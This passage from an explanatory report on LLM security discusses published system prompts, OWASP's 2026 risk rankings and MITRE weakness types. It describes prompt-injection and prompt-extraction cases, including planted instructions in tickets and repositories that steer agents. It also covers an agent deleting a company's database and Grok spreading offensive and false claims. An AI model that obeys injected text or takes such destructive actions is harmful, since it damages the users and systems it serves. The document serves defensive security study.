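A company can follow OWASP's advice by designing its software on the assumption that the prompt will leak, and still seek this legal protection through terms of use that forbid customers from extracting the prompt.

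### Companies that publish their prompts

Anthropic has published system prompts for its Claude apps since 2024, and xAI has published prompts for its chatbot Grok since 2025. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator System Prompt Transparency* (2025) found that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had not published the system prompts for their leading systems as of November 2025.

Anthropic keeps earlier versions of Claude's system prompts online, so outsiders can see what it changes. *Claude's new system prompt really doesn't want to reproduce song lyrics* (Willison, 2026) compares the prompts for Claude Fable 5 and Fable 5.1. The newer prompt has long rules against reproducing lyrics and drawing copyrighted characters, which Anthropic added within days of news that two music publishers were suing it. The prompt no longer tells Claude to warn an abusive user once before ending the conversation.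 It also drops explicit rules meant to stop users becoming dependent on Claude, such as one against inviting them to continue a conversation.

The new rules even cover what Claude should do when a user rewords a request it has refused. Anyone trying to get around the rules can study them in advance, and Anthropic evidently accepts this. That is some evidence that refusal rules don't have to be secret, but it doesn't show that publishing them is harmless. Anthropic can also train its models to follow the rules, whereas a developer using someone else's model may have little besides the prompt.

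Anthropic does not publish everything that Claude reads. Its *System prompts* explains that the pages for current models give one version of the core prompt, used in some chats with web search turned off. Willison notes that they do not cover Claude Code or Cowork. When he asked Fable 5.1 about the tool for ending conversations, it described detailed rules that were not in the published prompt. It attributed them to separate blocks of text for features such as memory, web search and file creation. A model can be wrong about its own context, but this account fits Anthropic's description of the published text as one version of a core prompt. The missing blocks include tool instructions, which Meiri ranks among the most useful information for an attacker. Anthropic's practice is therefore weak evidence about the risk of disclosing those instructions.

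xAI's stated reason for not protecting its prompts, which Willison quotes, is that users should be able to see what it asks Grok to do. Two incidents in 2025 show why they might want to. In May, Grok told users that its creators had instructed it to accept claims of "white genocide" as real. xAI blamed an unauthorised change by an employee, according to the Future of Life Institute. In July, Grok produced antisemitic posts, and xAI partly blamed a sentence in the system prompt about not being afraid to offend people. Willison found that this sentence did not appear anywhere in the history of the published prompts. Anyone who relied on them would have missed the instruction that xAI itself considered responsible.

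xAI's published prompts may also be out of date. SourcePulse's *grok-prompts*, a tracker's page on the repository, showed at the end of May 2026 that xAI had last changed it about six months earlier. In April, Willison (2026) had called Anthropic the only major AI lab to publish the prompts for its user-facing chat systems.

Outsiders can check a published system prompt by extracting the one in use and comparing the two, as Zheng and colleagues did with Grok. A defence that blocked all extraction would have prevented that check.

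## How OWASP classifies these flaws

The 2025 edition of OWASP's Top 10 for LLM Applications, a ranked list of risks, advises assuming that users will discover the system prompt. OWASP replaced that edition in August 2026 and changed the name, scope and rank of the entry on prompts. The list has no legal force, but Respan, which sells tools for testing AI agents, says auditors and corporate buyers treat it as a baseline. A flaw without a clear place on the list may therefore get less attention than it deserves.

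### Three editions

The table shows the ranks of the entries most relevant to hallucinated tool calls, output handling and prompt leakage. OWASP published the 2025 edition in November 2024.

| Entry in 2026 | 2023 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt Injection | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Sensitive Information Disclosure | 6 | 2 | 2 |
| Excessive Agency | 8 | 6 | 3 |
| Supply Chain | 5 | 3 | 4 |
| Unbounded Consumption | 4 (Model Denial of Service) | 10 | 6 |
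| Misinformation | 9 (Overreliance) | 9 | 7 |
| Hidden Context Exposure | none | 7 (System Prompt Leakage) | 8 |
| Improper Output Handling | 2 (Insecure Output Handling) | 5 | 10 |

The remaining places in 2026 belong to Data and Model Poisoning (fifth) and Vector and Embedding Weaknesses (ninth).

An entry's number is also its rank, so the same number can refer to different flaws in different editions. LLM07 was Insecure Plugin Design in 2023 and System Prompt Leakage in 2025, and it is now Misinformation, so a security report's reference to LLM07 is ambiguous without a year. Insecure Plugin Design no longer has its own entry because OWASP split the topic between Excessive Agency, which covers what a tool may do, and Supply Chain, which covers where the tool came from.

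Readers can also easily consult the wrong list. Pages about a "2026 list" written before August 2026 do not match the published one. Eric (*OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications 全覽*, 2026) found that on 12 August, OWASP's overview page still presented the 2025 list as the latest.

### What the 2026 entries cover

*Improper Output Handling* keeps its basic definition, but Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026) reports that the entry now explicitly includes terminals and code editors that act on escape sequences, and chat windows that automatically fetch resources named in a reply. The image leaks in Microsoft's and GitHub's assistants belong in this entry. OWASP also added insecure code that AI assistants write at scale, which fits less well because an editor can display such code safely and it is dangerous only when someone runs it.

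*Hidden Context Exposure* covers the unauthorised extraction, inference or reconstruction of anything the application gives the model but does not show to users. Besides the system prompt, this includes tool descriptions and policy text retrieved from a document store. Because the entry includes inference as well as leaks of text, it would also cover a customer discovering the online shop's £50 refund threshold by trial and error. OWASP rates these exposures from informational to critical, depending on how much they help an attacker. That range can fit both Microsoft's refusal to treat a leaked Copilot prompt as a vulnerability and the medium ratings from Alibaba and Baidu.

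*Excessive Agency* covers damaging actions that follow from unexpected, ambiguous or manipulated model output, whatever caused that output. Its root causes are too many functions, too many permissions and too much autonomy. At least two of these contributed to the loss of PocketOS's database, because the agent's token could delete storage volumes and nobody had to confirm the deletion. The entry rose three places, but OWASP added little to its text, according to *なぜ今、OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications 2026を読むべきか 第2回* (2026), a column by the Japanese technology company NTTデータ先端技術.

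*Misinformation* is wrong, incomplete, unsupported or misleading output that seems credible enough to influence a person, an automated workflow or an agent. The shop's assistant produces Misinformation if it promises 60 days for returns when the shop allows 30. This error fails the three-condition test for a vulnerability, but OWASP's list ranks risks, which is a broader category.

*Supply Chain* covers third-party models, training data and *adapters* (small add-ons that change a model's behaviour) as well as ordinary software packages, according to SC Media, which produced its summary with OWASP. The 2026 edition adds cases where a model file is not what its publisher claims.

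*Prompt Injection* now includes instructions hidden in images or audio, and injected text that stays in an application's memory and affects later sessions. In one of OWASP's new examples, text planted in a support ticket or issue tracker makes a model act with its user's credentials. The seller's note in the shop's order record works the same way.

*Sensitive Information Disclosure* covers confidential data leaked through any unauthorised channel, including tool-call arguments, logs and the timing of replies. *Unbounded Consumption* covers uncontrolled use of a model, such as requests that cost an attacker almost nothing but run up large bills for the application's owner. *Data and Model Poisoning* covers tampering with the data that a model learns from or retrieves. *Vector and Embedding Weaknesses* covers flaws in the similarity search that selects documents for the context.

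### How OWASP set the 2026 ranks

Earlier editions relied entirely on the judgement of practitioners. For 2026, OWASP also collected 7,714 incidents from public vulnerability databases and a database of harm caused by AI. The project built classifiers to sort them, ReversingLabs reports, and 6,639 incidents (86%) had enough detail to classify. OWASP then combined the two kinds of evidence:

score = 0.75 × vote + 0.25 × incidents.

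The project's leaders gave the practitioners' vote more weight than the incident data so that one noisy year of data could not override it. The data's one-quarter weight was still enough to move an entry when the vote and the incidents differed widely.

The quantities in the formula were probably not simple ranks. Prompt injection came first in the vote but would have missed the top ten on incident counts, so its weighted average rank would have been at least

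0.75 × 1 + 0.25 × 11 = 3.5.

If OWASP had simply averaged the ranks, Sensitive Information Disclosure, which ranked similarly in the vote and the incidents, would have come first with an average of about 2. OWASP presumably used scores that also reflect the size of each lead. It must also have sorted the incidents into more than ten categories, because prompt injection fell outside the top ten.

### What a rank can show

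OWASP attributes prompt injection's low incident count to a "defense effect". Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* quotes its reasoning: "Teams fight injection hard, so fewer clean exploits reach a public database". To see how far this goes, suppose the number of recorded incidents is

N = a × s × r,

where *a* is the number of attempted attacks, *s* the share that succeed, and *r* the share of successes that end up in a public database under the heading of prompt injection. OWASP's explanation is that defences keep *s* low. But a low *r* would produce the same count, and there are good reasons to expect one. Several large companies exclude some or all prompt injection from their security bounties. Vulnerability records also often name the result of an attack, such as code execution, so a classifier may file an injection under another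 category.

Invicti concludes from the low count that the defences are working, but the data cannot show this. Steve Wilson, the project's co-chair, told ReversingLabs that attackers are improving their injection techniques faster than models are learning to detect them, which gives some reason to doubt Invicti's conclusion. Defences outside the model could still keep successful attacks rare, but testing this would require an estimate of how many people attempt them.

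Misinformation showed the opposite pattern, ranking near the bottom of the vote but near the top of the incident record. Practitioners may have a blind spot here, as OWASP believes, but the result probably also depends on which databases were chosen. A wrong answer can cause harm without any software flaw, so a database of AI harms will include cases that a vulnerability database leaves out.

A category's rank therefore mainly reflects what practitioners worry about, adjusted for what gets recorded. It doesn't measure how severe a flaw is in a particular application. For example, the code-execution flaw in Langflow was urgent for Langflow's users even though it belongs to the category OWASP ranks tenth.

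Changes in rank are even easier to misread. Unbounded Consumption climbed the most, from tenth to sixth, but much of the coverage led with Excessive Agency, and Invicti calls its move from sixth to third the biggest climb on the list. Larry Maccherone, founder of Lumenize, disputes Excessive Agency's high rank. He told ReversingLabs that an AI system needs considerable freedom to find and repair its own security gaps. That is a fair objection to restrictions, but it doesn't show that agents with broad permissions cause less damage. An agent could also work out its repairs on a copy of the system.

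Improper Output Handling fell five places to tenth, the largest move in either direction. Advait Patel, who created an OWASP security tool, told ReversingLabs that it dropped "because everything above it got more urgent". This explains only part of the fall. Excessive Agency, Unbounded Consumption and Misinformation all overtook it, which alone would have put it eighth. Hidden Context Exposure and Vector and Embedding Weaknesses also overtook it, even though each slipped one place. It is unclear from the ranks whether the vote or the incidents caused this, and neither would prove that applications now handle output more safely.

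### Why hallucinated tool calls have no entry of their own

Respan reports that OWASP put new kinds of attack into existing entries in 2026 because adding narrow categories would have fragmented the list without any benefit. Hallucinated tool calls also have no separate entry, and how they are classified depends on what happens after the model makes the mistake.

If a false assumption leads to a wrong action, the assumption falls under Misinformation. If the action does damage because the agent had more power than it needed, Excessive Agency also applies. An invented package name becomes a Supply Chain problem once an attacker registers it. An agent that keeps retrying a failed call can fall under Unbounded Consumption.

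OWASP's classification is not entirely consistent. *LLM05:2025 Improper Output Handling* lists invented software packages as an example of that flaw, because a developer might download malware published under the made-up name. The same entry contrasts output handling with "Overreliance", although the 2025 list renamed that category "Misinformation".

A call to `cancel_shipment`, a function the shop never built, may only return an error message. Such a call hardly fits any entry, which is reasonable because it harms nobody. But without a single entry for the whole problem, a team working through the list might assign each part to a different test and never check what its agent does when a tool or file is missing. A new entry would overlap with at least four existing ones, so OWASP's decision is defensible, and teams can add the missing test themselves.

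### Three cases on two lists

OWASP published a separate Top 10 for Agentic Applications, labelled 2026, on 9 December 2025. Its risks include goal hijacking, tool misuse, privilege abuse, memory poisoning and rogue agents, according to CyberSaint's *What is the OWASP Top 10 for LLM and Agentic AI*. The LLM list is meant for a model that is one component of an application, while the agentic list is for a model that can call tools, keep memory between sessions and affect other systems.

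Utter (2026), in *OWASP Now Has Two AI Top 10s*, describes the division more simply, saying that the LLM list is for securing the model layer and the agentic list is for securing the execution layer. Excessive Agency doesn't fit that division, because it concerns tools and permissions but remains on the LLM list, with a cross-reference to the agentic one. The shop's assistant is also hard to place, because it can issue refunds but keeps no memory between sessions. OWASP acknowledges that many incidents fall on the boundary and advises developers to read both lists.

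The table applies the two lists to cases that researchers have demonstrated. The assignments follow from the definitions and are not OWASP's own rulings.

| Case | LLM list, 2026 | Agentic list, December 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| A coding agent fetches a squatted repository and runs the attacker's script | Misinformation, Supply Chain, Prompt Injection, Excessive Agency | Agentic supply chain, goal hijacking, unexpected code execution |
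| A user gets a chatbot to write and run a query that deletes a table | Improper Output Handling, Excessive Agency | Tool misuse, privilege abuse |
| A travel planner reveals an API key in its system prompt | Hidden Context Exposure, Sensitive Information Disclosure | Privilege abuse, if someone misuses the key |

The squatted repository attack involves four OWASP entries. The model supplies a false address (Misinformation), and the agent fetches the project without verifying who published it (Supply Chain). Instructions in the project then steer the agent (Prompt Injection), which runs a script with the user's permissions (Excessive Agency). A defence at any of these points could stop the attack, so classifying it under a single entry would obscure the other three places to defend.

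For the SQL query, OWASP's label can lead a developer to choose the wrong fix. OWASP's 2025 entry on output handling describes almost the same scenario, in which a user asks a chat feature to delete every table. The entry recommends parameterised queries for all database operations that involve model output, but these can't help when the model writes the whole query. The read-only account that stopped the deletion in Pedro and colleagues' tests is a remedy for a different category, Excessive Agency. The Prompt Injection category applies only loosely to their simplest attack, which used no trick.

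The API key belongs under both Sensitive Information Disclosure and Hidden Context Exposure. Eric explains that the first entry covers what leaks, while the second covers a particularly common place for it to leak from. The agentic list has no close counterpart to Hidden Context Exposure and becomes relevant mainly when someone uses the key.

OWASP's diagram of the 2026 list also shows this overlap. As Eric describes it, the outer ring contains ways into a system, the middle ring contains amplifiers that make an attack worse, and the centre contains the final impacts. Hidden Context Exposure, Excessive Agency, Improper Output Handling and Vector and Embedding Weaknesses are in the middle ring, with dashed outlines to show that they can also belong elsewhere.

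Eric also compared the recommended defences and found that, for six of the ten entries, they amounted to least privilege, authorisation outside the model, or validation at the sink. The exact label therefore matters less to a developer fixing an application than to someone counting incidents.

### MITRE's weakness types

An appendix to the 2026 list maps its risks to nine other frameworks, including the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), a catalogue maintained by the US non-profit MITRE. Each CWE type describes a mistake in a product, whereas an OWASP entry may combine mistakes, attacks and consequences.

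MITRE's *CWE-1426*, Improper Validation of Generative AI Output, sounds like the equivalent of Improper Output Handling. It applies when a product does not sufficiently check a model's output against its security, content or privacy policy. But MITRE discourages people from assigning it to real vulnerabilities, because the definition may change and people often misinterpret it. MITRE suggests the older CWE-94 (code injection) if output goes straight into a component that runs code, and CWE-116 if the product should have encoded the output.

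MITRE compares many of these flaws to *second-order SQL injection*, in which an attacker's text is stored and does damage later, when another part of the program uses it. Here the text passes through a model instead of storage, but on this view the receiving component contains the same familiar mistake.

MITRE's *CWE-1427* is the counterpart of Prompt Injection. It covers prompts built so that the model fails to distinguish a user's text from the developer's instructions. MITRE lets people assign it to real vulnerabilities but warns that another type may fit better when the text comes from an outside source the product should not have trusted. That caveat could exclude some of the most serious cases, including the squatted repository and the emails used to attack Copilot.

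One of MITRE's examples for CWE-1427 gives poor advice about protecting a secret token in an agent's system prompt. The improved version adds instructions not to reveal the token. MITRE writes that this significantly reduces the risk, which is hard to reconcile with Zheng and colleagues' results for simple instructions. MITRE then makes a better recommendation, to redesign the application so that the prompt contains no secret.

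Few vulnerability records use either type. GCVE's *Improper Validation of Generative AI Output* lists three for CWE-1426, and vuln.today's *Improper Neutralization of Input Used for LLM Prompting* lists 17 for CWE-1427. At least one of the 17 looks like a typing error for CWE-427, the type for unsafe search paths. It concerns building-control software that can load an attacker's file in place of the genuine one, and has no apparent connection with language models. Counting prompt injections by this label alone would give a very low and partly wrong figure.

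Some records list two types for one flaw. CIRCL, Luxembourg's computer incident response centre, has a November 2026 record about a flaw in Kiro Web, an Amazon coding service. An attacker could run commands in a customer's online workspace by getting the agent to repeat specially written content. The record lists both CWE-1427 and CWE-78, the type for operating-system command injection. Both types fit because the prompt let the attacker's text in and another component then executed it.

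In April 2026 MITRE grouped 17 weakness types relevant to AI products in its *CWE VIEW*, but only four are specific to AI. MITRE lists "Excessive Agency" as another name for CWE-250, running with unnecessary privileges, but CWE-250 matches only the excessive permissions in OWASP's entry, not the excessive functions or autonomy. It still describes the table-deleting query better than CWE-1426 does, because the database account had a privilege the chatbot did not need.

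None of the 17 types specifically covers exposing hidden instructions or requesting something that does not exist. CWE-1434 is the closest to hallucination, and it applies when a developer's settings make a model produce too many errors. Two older types outside the group fit better. A key in a system prompt resembles a hard-coded credential (CWE-798), and an agent that runs a squatted project has downloaded code without checking its origin or integrity (CWE-494).
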